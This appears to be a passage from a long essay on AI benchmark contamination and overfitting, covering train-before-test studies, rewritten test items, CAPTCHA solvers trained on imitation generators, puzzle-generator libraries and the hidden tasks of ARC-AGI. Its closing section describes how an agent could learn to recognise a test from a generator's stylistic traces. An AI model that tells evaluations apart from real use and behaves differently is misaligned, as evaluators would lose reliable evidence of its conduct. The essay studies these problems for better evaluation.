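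On MMLU, then, the gains were not gains in knowledge, which the test is meant to measure. The GSM8K gains are harder to interpret. A model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may well have become better at mathematics, and giving every model the same training would close the gap in that case too. The adjustment shows where an advantage came from, but not whether it reflects an improvement in the ability being tested.

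The newer models were still useful. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B for similar pretraining compute, and a smaller model takes much less compute to run.

Developers can apply the same idea to an entire pretraining corpus. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. A small classifier learns to recognise the top-scoring tenth, and the developer then trains only on the tenth of the corpus that the classifier scores highest. The method needs public examples of the kind of question the test contains, not the hidden items.

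### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that evaluators should give every model the same task-specific training before a test, because they can't reliably detect or forbid training on the test task. They draw this lesson from the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage there. The organisers of later Games didn't ban altitude training, and it became a normal part of an athlete's preparation.

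Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned each of 61 models on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks, 1,464 combinations in all, and then scored it on that benchmark's separate test set. The test items still have to be new to the models, but the distribution doesn't have to be secret, because every model is trained on examples from it.

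Kendall's τ measures how well two benchmarks agree about which models are better. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs without the training and about 88% with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

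Zhang and colleagues say the procedure measures a model's potential, meaning how well it can do after adaptation. This is useful to a company that plans to adapt a model to its own work, but much less useful to someone who will use the model as it comes. Suppose the marketplace evaluator gave every trading agent the same thousand selling cascades to learn from. Agent A, which passes only 30% of cascades, might catch up with agent B and earn the same score. But customers would get agent A without the extra training, and it would still lose their money in the next cascade. The procedure would also suit a safety test like AILuminate badly, because the public would never use the model that the evaluator had scored.

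Agreement between benchmarks also doesn't prove that they measure the right thing. After the extra training, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and this factor tended to rise with pretraining compute. That may be because the procedure removes differences in preparation, as Zhang and colleagues believe, but some of those differences could be real strengths. A developer who had spent months making a model good at medicine would lose much of that lead once every rival model had been trained on the same medical questions.

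Zhang and colleagues have evidence that the rankings are more than a product of fine-tuning. They measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent to be in any model's training data. For base models, rankings on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with benchmark rankings afterwards (average τ = 0.78). The agreement was weaker for models already trained to follow instructions (average τ = 0.51).

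The procedure can also be hard to apply, because many newer benchmarks come without training data and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models easily. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids the need for a training set by using reinforcement learning at test time. This brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, closer together, much as ordinary fine-tuning does. Restrictions on fine-tuning are still an obstacle for many of the models that buyers most want to compare.

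### Rewritten copies of test items

Training material usually helps more the closer it is to the test. In *DCR*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of several models on four kinds of text: general material on the test's subject, research papers about the test, its items without answers, and its items with answers. General material raised one small model's accuracy on SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, from 29% to 39%, and the items without answers raised it to 95%. On GSM8K, general material barely raised the score, from 4.9% to 5.4%, while the items without answers raised it to 13.7%.

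Some of the gain on SST-2 may come from learning the answer format rather than from understanding sentences better. Guessing would score about 50%, so a model that starts at 29% is probably failing to answer in the required form. Xu and colleagues report results only on the three benchmarks whose material they added, so we can't tell whether the model became better at judging sentiment elsewhere.

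Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did include other tests in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They study semantic duplicates, training examples that differ in wording from a test item but teach a model how to solve it. One item in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The researchers found a different program for the same job in the published training data of the model Olmo 3.

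Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the programming site CodeForces. Olmo's developers had filtered out copies of test items, but filters of this kind compare wording. None of the standard methods the researchers tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

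To measure the effect, they split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or rewritten copies of one half. They then tested it on both halves and on a different benchmark from a related field. For MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, the related benchmark was True Detective, a set of mysteries. For MBPP, a programming test, it was HumanEval, which also tests programming.

| Accuracy after training | Half with copies in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
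|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no extra training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, rewritten copies | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MBPP, no extra training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, rewritten copies | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by more than 20 points on stories it had never seen, as much as it did on stories it had seen, so withholding the second half of the test gave no protection. But the model did not improve on True Detective. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the model learns something that carries over to the rest of the benchmark but not beyond it.

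The True Detective result is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on True Detective before the extra training, and guessing would score about 24%. The mysteries may be too hard for the model, in which case its score could stay flat even if its reasoning had improved. The training examples also included worked reasoning from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which may have taught Olmo a generally better way to approach such stories.

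The MBPP results are easier to interpret. Training on exact copies helped mostly with the copied problems, which looks like memorisation. Training on rewritten copies raised the score by 7 points on the half of the problems that had not been copied, and by 12 points on HumanEval. A model trained on the rewritten copies would have learned something about programming, even though the examples came from a test.

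Training on rewritten copies of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, raised accuracy little or not at all, and the most heavily altered copies lowered it by about 9 points. But Olmo's earlier training had already included exact copies of about half of the test, an error its developers have since fixed, so these results are weak evidence of how rewritten copies would affect a model that hadn't seen the test.

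Training only on copies of one test is an extreme case, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a more realistic mixture. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and added rewritten copies of 125 MuSR stories to ordinary training data, each at that rate. Across three models, this raised accuracy on the unseen stories by 10 to 11 points compared with training on clean data. For Olmo, part of that difference arose because the accuracy of the model trained on clean data fell from 57% to 51% in the second half of the run. The rate is realistic for each story, but together the copies made up 5% of the training set, a share that few developers would give to one kind of puzzle by accident.

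Spiesberger and colleagues also consider a more basic objection, that developers may be right to cover every common task in training instead of hoping that models will generalise. The MBPP duplicates partly support this objection. Programmers often need to flatten a list, so both the test and the internet contain programs that do it. Like the question about the price of a monthly pass in Talwar's transit app, this task belongs in both the training data and the test. The objection is much weaker for MuSR, since hardly anyone needs a chatbot to solve that kind of story.

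Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, call this kind of leak distributional, meaning that the items are new but the model has learned the pattern. They argue that a private test set protects only against leaks of the items themselves. They propose that evaluators decide in advance on changes that shouldn't affect the answer or the skill required, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra clause, and then report scores on both the original and the changed items. They also suggest drawing new items from a published generator.

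The MuSR results suggest that new items from the same generator would not be enough. The researchers made one kind of rewritten copy by regenerating the stories, and training on these copies raised the score on the unseen half to 86%. A model that has learned how a generator builds its stories will probably do just as well on new stories from that generator.

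## Experiments: training on the generator's output

Spiesberger and colleagues made their training material from a limited stock of test items. A developer who has the generator can instead make as many items as the available computing power allows. The developer usually gets the correct answers without extra work, because a program that builds a puzzle can also check the solution. Several groups have trained systems this way and then tested them both on new items from the same generator and on other material.

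### A public program with a secret draw

CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites ask visitors to type, are an early example. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) defines a CAPTCHA as a program that can generate and grade tests that most people pass and current programs fail. The paper describes a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science, in which students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs that voted thousands of times. The two schools collected more than 21,000 votes each, and MIT won by 124, while no other school reached 1,000.

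Von Ahn and colleagues wanted the test program's code to be public. They assumed that an attacker knows exactly how the test works, apart from the random numbers behind each image, so the generator is public and only its seed is secret. They ruled out tests that depend on a secret database or secret code, such as one that picks a paragraph from a large secret book, or has a computer write one, and asks whether the paragraph makes sense. Programs of the time might well have failed that test, but anyone who got hold of the book could pass it without any advance in AI.

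If the code is public, security has to come from the difficulty of the task. Von Ahn and colleagues thought that society would benefit whether the test kept programs out or somebody solved a useful problem in AI. If they were right, an evaluator could publish any generator of hard items without worrying about tuning, because a program could pass only by acquiring the skill.

Von Ahn and colleagues' own definition of an AI problem weakens this argument. A problem consists of a set of instances, a probability distribution D over them and a function that gives the answers. A program solves it by answering correctly often enough on instances drawn from D. If D covers only one website's CAPTCHAs, a program that can read only that website's letters counts as a solution. They advised choosing problems that are useful to solve, but the definition doesn't require it.

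### Rebuilding a generator from its output

Attackers who don't have a website's CAPTCHA generator can write an imitation. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) assumes an attacker has no access to the true generator and very few labelled images. The researchers wrote their own program to draw CAPTCHAs in various styles and trained a neural network on its output.

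Ye, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Yet Another Text Captcha Solver*, automated much of this work. They attacked 11 types of CAPTCHA that protected 32 of the 50 most popular websites. For each type, they went through the same steps:

1. They collected 500 real images and had people type in the answers.
2. They adjusted a drawing program, which controlled features such as font, rotation and overlap, until a second program could pick out fewer than 5% of the imitations.
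3. They trained a solver on 200,000 imitations.
4. They trained it a little further on the 500 real images.

They then tested each solver on 1,000 other real images. The table gives the success rates for six of the 11 types.

| | Trained on imitations only | Then trained on 500 real images |
|---|---|---|
| Sohu | 83% | 92% |
| eBay | 52% | 86.6% |
| Microsoft | 36.6% | 69.6% |
| Wikipedia | 7% | 78% |
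| Baidu | 6% | 34% |
| Google | 0% | 3% |

One person could collect and label the 500 images in under four hours. Ye and colleagues write that earlier work suggested such a solver would need more than 2.3 million.

The Wikipedia result shows how narrow the learned skill can be. The imitations passed the checking program, but a solver trained on 200,000 of them could read only 7% of the real images. It had apparently learned to read the imitation's letters, and that skill carried over poorly to very similar letters from another program. Training on a few hundred real examples fixed most of the problem.

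Researchers usually count a CAPTCHA as broken once a program can solve 1% of its images, so even Google's failed. Von Ahn and colleagues had suggested making visitors pass several times in a row. A program that succeeds 3% of the time would pass twice only 0.09% of the time, while a person who succeeds 90% of the time would still pass twice 81% of the time. But this works only if people are better at the task than programs, and the Sohu solver would pass twice 85% of the time.

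Ye and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they had the generator, another CAPTCHA program. They trained solvers on 200,000 of its images and tested them on 2,000 new ones. When the program only rotated the letters by up to 30 degrees, the solver read every image. When it made neighbouring letters overlap by 10 pixels, the solver read 25%. A large supply of labelled items therefore didn't guarantee a high score, although that much overlap makes the images hard for people too.

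Developers can also imitate newer CAPTCHAs, which ask visitors to do more than read letters. *CaptchaMind* (2026) describes a program that generates eight types of task modelled on commercial CAPTCHAs, along with the steps needed to solve them. Fifty volunteers tried to sort real screenshots from generated ones, and the researchers concluded that people couldn't tell them apart.

Outsiders have rebuilt a generator by hand for ARC, Chollet's collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each public task came with only a few examples of its rule. In 2024 Michael Hodel released a program for each of the 400 public training tasks that applies the task's rule to new grids. Developers can now practise on practically unlimited versions of those tasks. Hodel's programs can't produce ARC's hidden tasks, because those follow other rules.

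An evaluator who publishes sample items and hides the generator should therefore expect developers to build a rough copy of it. How much the copy helps depends on how closely it matches the original and whether developers can get a few hundred real items to correct it.

### Libraries of puzzle generators

Developers of language models now routinely use generators for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each answer, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Generators suit this method because nobody has to write the problems or mark the answers by hand.

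In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released more than 100 generators of problems in algebra, geometry, logic, games and other subjects. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on several tasks from one subject and tested it on a task from the same subject that they had left out of training. Accuracy rose in all five subjects tested, by 11.7 percentage points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithms, 6.3 in arithmetic, 3.3 in games and 2 in a group of pattern-recognition tasks. Each test had only 50 problems, so a gain of 2 points equals one problem.

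Training on one subject sometimes helped more with another. A model trained on algorithmic tasks gained 29 points in algebra and 22 in geometry. Some of this gain may come from learning the answer format rather than from a general improvement in reasoning. The untrained model got less than 1% of the geometry problems right, which suggests that it may not have answered in the required format. Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the rapid early progress in training to the model learning the format.

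They also trained models on the library's mathematical tasks and tested them on two established collections of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, Qwen and a similar-sized Llama model each gained half a point, which is within the margin of error. On MATH, a harder collection, Qwen gained 9.7 points and Llama only 1.1. Qwen2.5's pretraining data may well have included many well-known benchmark problems, and some researchers have raised Qwen2.5 models' scores with random or incorrect rewards, which seldom works for Llama models. The Llama result is therefore probably a better guide to how much the models learned from the generated tasks.

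*Enigmata* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance and several universities, gives a clearer comparison between a generator's own items and outside tests. Its library has 36 types of puzzle, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and code-breaking, and 30 have generators. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on correct solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning. Both stages used equal numbers of puzzles and mathematics problems. The researchers then tested the model on new Enigmata puzzles, an outside collection of puzzles called KOR-Bench, and the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils.

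| | New Enigmata puzzles | KOR-Bench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.6% | 54.7% | 16.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 46.6% | 61.0% | 62.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 62.6% | 65.0% | 60.6% |

The model gained 50 points on Enigmata's own puzzles and 10 on the outside ones. Another table in the paper lists the starting score on Enigmata as 8.2%, which would make the difference slightly larger. The increase on AIME came entirely from the fine-tuning stage, which included mathematics solutions, so it isn't evidence that puzzles teach mathematics. The researchers saw no benefit to mathematics from the puzzles for this model.

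*Enigmata* reports a small gain in a larger model, Seed1.5-Thinking. Two copies were trained in the same way, except that one also received 20,000 Enigmata puzzles, and that copy scored between 0.4 and 1.9 points higher on four tests of mathematics and science. The largest gain was on a 30-problem AIME exam, where 1.9 points is a little over half a problem. *SynLogic*, which presents a similar library, also reports that adding its puzzles to mathematics and programming tasks made training on those subjects more efficient.

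Access to a generator helped much more with some puzzles than with others. By the end of training, the Enigmata model solved 96% of the code-breaking puzzles but only 30% of the sequential ones, such as sliding tiles into order. Reinforcement learning slightly lowered its score on graph puzzles, from 55.1% to 54.0%. In a separate experiment, adding more Enigmata data kept raising the score on Enigmata's own puzzles, but too much slightly lowered scores on outside puzzles. This closely resembles overfitting, even though the training and test puzzles were all different.

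### One generator or hundreds

The best evidence on what makes such training carry over comes from Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*. They wrote 400 generators, each with a program that checks the answers and a setting for difficulty. They held out 50 generators at random and drew 50 problems from each, for a test of 2,500 problems from generators that no model had trained on.

Zeng and colleagues then trained copies of four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the other generators, with the same training set-up each time. Each larger collection contained all the smaller ones. For all four models, training on more generators led to higher accuracy on the 50 held-out generators. A single generator can produce unlimited problems, so the benefit of adding generators came from variety and not from the amount of data.

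In the same study, Zeng and colleagues compared fixed ranges of difficulty with an adaptive method that moves to the next setting once the model gets 90% of the current hardest problems right. The sorting generator, for example, asks the model to put a list of roughly 3 × 1.1^d numbers in order, where d is the difficulty setting, so a list has about three numbers at settings 0 and 1 and about 18 at setting 19. With a low fixed range, the model mastered the hardest lists available and then stopped learning. With a very wide range, most problems were too easy or too hard to teach it much. The adaptive method did as well as or better than the fixed ranges on new problems from settings 0 to 19, and better on the held-out generators.

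A developer with the whole generator can therefore train a model on items as hard as those in the official test, or harder. Hiding the difficulty setting would give the evaluator little protection, because the developer can train on harder and harder items until the model stops improving.

A test at higher difficulty settings can still be informative if the developer hasn't trained on them. Stojanovski and colleagues gave models easy and hard versions of their tasks without further training. The score of o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, fell by 72 points on programming tasks and 34 on graph problems. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that such models may be applying solution templates instead of robust strategies. But a system with the right strategy can also do worse on harder problems, since each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, so a drop in score doesn't show which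 explanation is correct.

Zeng and colleagues also measured gains outside their library. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on a large collection of ordinary training problems. Training on all 400 generators raised its average score on six outside tests of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.4 points. Continuing with the original problems raised it by 0.5 points, despite using more than three times as much computing time. This comparison rules out the possibility that any additional training would have had the same effect.

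Work in 2026 added more variety. *TRON* (2026) has 520 generators for problems with images. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) combines existing generators to make longer problems, and training on combinations of 50 generators worked about as well as training on 300 generators used separately. *Reasoning Core* (2026) compares large collections generator by generator, training models on written solutions instead of with rewards.

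### Telling a shortcut from a skill

A system trained on a generator's output may do well on new items from that generator because it has memorised the generator's outputs, found a shortcut that works only for that generator, or learned the general skill. The larger puzzle generators produce far too many items to memorise, so for them a shortcut is a more realistic worry than memorisation.

The Sudoku generator that Zeng and colleagues describe shows how such a shortcut could arise. It starts from one solved grid, rearranges it by swapping rows and columns and relabelling the numbers, and then blanks out some of the cells. There are about 6.7 sextillion valid grids of the standard size, but rearranging a single grid this way can produce at most about 1.2 trillion. That is still too many for any model to memorise, but the solutions all share patterns that most Sudoku grids lack, and a model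 that picked up on them could fill in cells without the reasoning that the puzzle is supposed to require. Zeng and colleagues don't report that any model did this. If one had, testing it on fresh puzzles from the generator wouldn't reveal the shortcut, but testing it on newspaper Sudokus probably would.

Templates carry the same risk. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 test cited in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), turns 100 GSM8K questions into templates and fills them with new names and numbers to make many controlled variants. Most models of the time did somewhat worse on the variants than on the originals, which suggested that they had partly relied on familiar wording or numbers. But, as with the trading days built from forty templates, a model trained on the templates' output needs to learn only 100 methods of solution.

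Nwadike and colleagues similarly argue that a model that has seen 10,000 problems of a certain kind may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern, which they compare to muscle memory, while a model that has seen only three may have to reason through the fourth. This matters when the evaluator uses the puzzles as evidence that a model can deal with unfamiliar problems. Completing a familiar pattern isn't always a defect, since most adults do long multiplication that way and an employer who needs long multiplication has no reason to object.

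We can separate the three explanations by testing the same skill with a generator that the developer hasn't used. The table shows what to expect if the first generator's output is too large to store in full.

| What the system has learned | Items it trained on | New items, same generator | New generator, same skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The items themselves | High | Low | Low |
| A shortcut for that generator | High | High | Low |
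| The general skill | High | High | High |

Enigmata's gains of 50 points on its own puzzles and 10 on outside ones suggest that training improved general skill somewhat, but that much of the improvement was specific to the library. The two tests differ in difficulty and starting score, so the ratio of these gains doesn't give the exact share of general skill.

The new generator also has to be different enough from the training generators. The 50 that Zeng and colleagues held out came from the same team as the training generators, with similar instructions and answer formats, and a random split may put closely related generators in both sets. The gain of 3.4 points on outside tests is smaller but harder to attribute to such similarities. If the new generator is too different, a low score might reflect an unfamiliar format or a task that is too hard.

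For the marketplace test, the evaluator could publish one simulator and write a second, with different code, in which selling cascades begin with a false rumour instead of a fall in prices. An agent that had learned to handle panics in general should cope with both. If it failed in the second, the evaluator could train a copy of it there to check that a good score was possible.

This comparison works only if developers haven't trained on the second simulator. *SAT-RL* (2026), a study of training language models for logical reasoning, uses 1,901 Enigmata puzzles as a test set. A high score would be good evidence of transfer for a model that had never been trained on Enigmata's public generators, but much weaker evidence for one that had. Evaluators who want to measure transfer therefore have to keep some generators secret or write new ones after developers have frozen their systems.

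## The record of AI benchmarks and contests with hidden parts

In March 2026 the ARC Prize organisers released a test whose hidden tasks deliberately differed from its public ones. They had kept the official tasks of the two earlier versions secret, but had come to believe that AI models were doing well on them partly because the models had learned the tasks' style.

### Public, semi-private and private tasks

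The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, runs a yearly contest and a leaderboard for commercial models. In the first two versions of its test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test taker has two attempts to apply it to a new grid. The scoring rule is public, and the foundation has no generator to hide because people wrote every task, each with a different rule.

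Besides its public training tasks, ARC-AGI-2 has public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which it also used for the standings during its 2025 contest. The private set decided the winners. According to eWeek, the organisers calibrated all three sets to be identically distributed, so that scores would be comparable. Developers could therefore learn a good deal about the hidden tasks by studying the public ones.

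The middle set is only semi-private because the foundation has to send its tasks to the companies whose models it tests. In its testing policy, ARC Prize requires every provider to agree not to keep the data, but it accepts that some tasks may leak over time and relies on releasing a new version of the test roughly once a year. Contest entries run without internet access, so the organisers don't have to send the private tasks to any developer. But this excludes commercial models, so the foundation can't use its best-protected tasks to test the strongest systems.

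Scores leak information about hidden tasks even when entries are run offline. Teams received about 10,000 scores on ARC-AGI-1's hidden tasks over four years of contests, and according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the ARC organisers suspect that this led to overfitting. The hidden set had 100 tasks, far fewer than the 10,000 items that Roelofs and colleagues suggest for such contests.

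The foundation also watches for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so the foundation expects overfitting to appear there first. If the gap between the two scores narrows, the semi-private tasks may also have leaked. But the gap also narrows when models approach 100% on both sets. And a model that has learned the general style of ARC tasks scores higher on both sets, so this check can't detect that kind of preparation.

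### Learning the style of ARC

The 2025 contest attracted 1,455 teams. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the winners scored 24% on the private tasks after training their model on many artificial ones. They also argue that a reasoning model can now overfit a test without seeing any hidden item, if the public and hidden tasks are too similar and the model has trained on enough public material.

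The evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as digits, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor this colour code, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)".

Gemini's training data almost certainly included ARC material. ARC's colour code is public, so this doesn't mean that a hidden task had leaked. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how much this familiarity affected Gemini's score or tell whether it was deliberate.

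*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, describes how a developer could prepare in this way on a large scale. A model writes new tasks in the ARC style, solves them and checks the solutions with a program. The developer trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the process, perhaps for millions of tasks. The developer has then in effect built a task generator, which the foundation never had, and a hidden task is likely to resemble something the model has practised.

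### Hidden games unlike the public ones

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The foundation's game studio made 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games. That is more than four hidden games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one.

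The public games show the format but leave out many of the mechanics in the hidden games. A developer could estimate the hidden distribution from the tuning environments of Whiteson and colleagues, but an estimate from the public games would be wrong, as the organisers intended.

The mismatch also makes it harder for honest developers to measure their progress. One entrant in the 2026 contest told ARC Prize that results on the public games didn't reliably predict the leaderboard score. It is also unclear which set is harder, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, whereas the foundation's testing policy now describes them as harder. Before accepting an outside developer's result, the foundation compares the public and semi-private scores. They must be within 3 points of each other for ARC-AGI-2 but only within 15 for ARC-AGI-3, so a system could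 be noticeably overfitted and still pass the ARC-AGI-3 check.

The scoring rule is public. A system's score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a person with a good but not exceptional result needs to finish the level and a is the number the system needs. The score is capped for systems that do much better than the person. If the person took 10 actions and the system took 100, the score is 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a developer who knows the rule has a reason to make the system think for a long time before each move. I wouldn't call this tuning to the test, because the foundation wanted to reward planning over blind trial and error.

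The paper distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. In the first, a developer prepares a system for the particular public games. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on those games by replaying human moves, to show how little a high score on them means. In the second, a developer prepares for games of this type in general, by training on imitations or by putting ARC-specific advice into the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Secret games prevent only the first kind, so the official leaderboard excludes harnesses made for the test.

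The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried the harnesses on the other public games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The foundation concludes that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the original three, so success seems to have carried over in the first case.

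### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, no leading commercial model scored above 0.5% on its semi-private games. Two months later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September.

The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-harness figures from *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal's (2026) news report on this year's results.

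| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the standard harness, a model can carry only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The provider's settings also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. In July OpenAI found that two general settings of this kind tripled an earlier model's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts such settings if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to all customers. The choice affects which model ranks first, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness and GPT-6.2 leads with the provider's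 settings.

Leaked games seem unlikely to explain scores close to 100%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. A model that had memorised the solutions wouldn't depend so much on remembering what it had just tried. Recordings of its play also show it working out each game's rules and writing them down in its own shorthand.

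The 2026 contest provides better evidence, because entrants' systems ran offline. The top scores were 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 and 91.25% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, where the previous year's winner scored 24%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a top-ranked system that had scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard. If that entry counted in the final ranking, it lost at least 3 points, since the winner scored 72.56%. A 3-point drop would be small after months of feedback.

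The contest results could still reflect preparation for this type of game. Frieder's system didn't train on the test games, but it had procedures for testing ideas about a game's rules and recording the wrong ideas. These procedures are useful for exploring any unfamiliar environment, but Frieder built them for this contest. ARC Prize considers GPT-6 Astra's result real progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games have a narrow format with fixed rules and goals. According to Faisal, the foundation hopes to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

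### Hidden copies of a public test

AILuminate, the chatbot safety test, draws its secret official prompts from the same pool as its practice prompts, an arrangement the ARC organisers abandoned. If a chatbot did much better on the practice prompts than on the official ones, its developer probably trained it too closely on the practice set. But a chatbot that had learned how the three suppliers write dangerous questions would do well on both sets.

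Training a chatbot to handle prompts like those from AILuminate's suppliers may be acceptable for a safety test, because it makes the chatbot safer if the prompts resemble what dangerous users really ask. But real users may phrase their requests in ways the suppliers didn't think of. No chatbot received the top grade when MLCommons published its first results in December 2024, so developers still had room to improve on the test.

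GSM1k, from 2024, is a hidden counterpart to GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a training-data company, describe it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They suspected that models had memorised GSM8K, so they had people write 1,205 new problems without help from language models, and matched them to the originals by the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. The original items, the specification and the scoring rule were public, but the new items were secret.

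Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that could more easily reproduce GSM8K's text tended to drop more. Memorisation had therefore inflated some scores, though by much less than many critics expected.

A matched copy can detect only that kind of inflation. Training on many similar problems, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied, should raise scores on GSM1k about as much as on GSM8K, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal it.

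### Contests with unfamiliar partners

When a test involves several agents, the evaluator can also hide who the other agents are. Researchers from Google DeepMind, MIT and the Cooperative AI Foundation did this in the 2023 Melting Pot contest. Entrants trained agents in small simulated worlds, including one where players get apples only if some of them spend time cleaning a river. Copies of an entrant's agent then played alongside other agents that the organisers had trained.

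Entrants could download the worlds and practise with example partners. They also knew that entries would be scored by the average reward of their own agents. The organisers withheld the scenarios used for the final ranking, so the agents had to play with unfamiliar partners in worlds that were already available for practice. Several entries outperformed the organisers' baseline agents.

The Concordia contest of 2024 used written stories instead. A language model acted as narrator, describing each situation and deciding the results of the agents' choices. Entrants wrote the code that determined what an agent remembered and how it chose its actions. They could practise on public scenarios such as haggling over a price or agreeing on a pub, while the organisers kept other scenarios for the final. The organisers found that the agents were still far from cooperating reliably in new situations,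 especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

Scores can fall between the practice and final stages of such a contest because developers have overfitted, or because the new partners are harder to work with. An evaluator can help distinguish these causes by running the same simple agent in both stages. If an entry loses 20 points and the simple agent loses 18, overfitting probably explains little of the entry's drop.

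Secret partners would suit the marketplace test well. The evaluator could publish the simulator and all its settings but keep the other traders secret. A developer could then prepare for selling cascades in general, but not for a particular seller who always panics at the same price.

| | Items | How items are made | Distribution | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Hidden | By hand | Public sample from the same distribution | Public |
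| ARC-AGI-3 | Hidden | By hand, to published design rules | Public sample deliberately different | Public |
| AILuminate | Hidden | By suppliers, to instructions | Practice sample from the same pool | Standard public, judges hidden |
| GSM1k | Hidden | By hand, to match GSM8K | Matched to a public test | Public |
| Melting Pot contest | Final partners hidden | Public worlds, hidden training of partners | Example scenarios public | Public |
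| Concordia contest | Final scenarios hidden | Public simulator | Example scenarios public | Public |

### Recognising a test by its style

Gemini's use of the ARC colour code is a mild example of a wider problem: a generator leaves traces in everything it produces. In the marketplace, every simulated day might have a round number of traders, sellers with names from one short list, and messages with no typing errors. An agent could learn to associate these signs with a test and recognise them even on a day that nobody had seen before.

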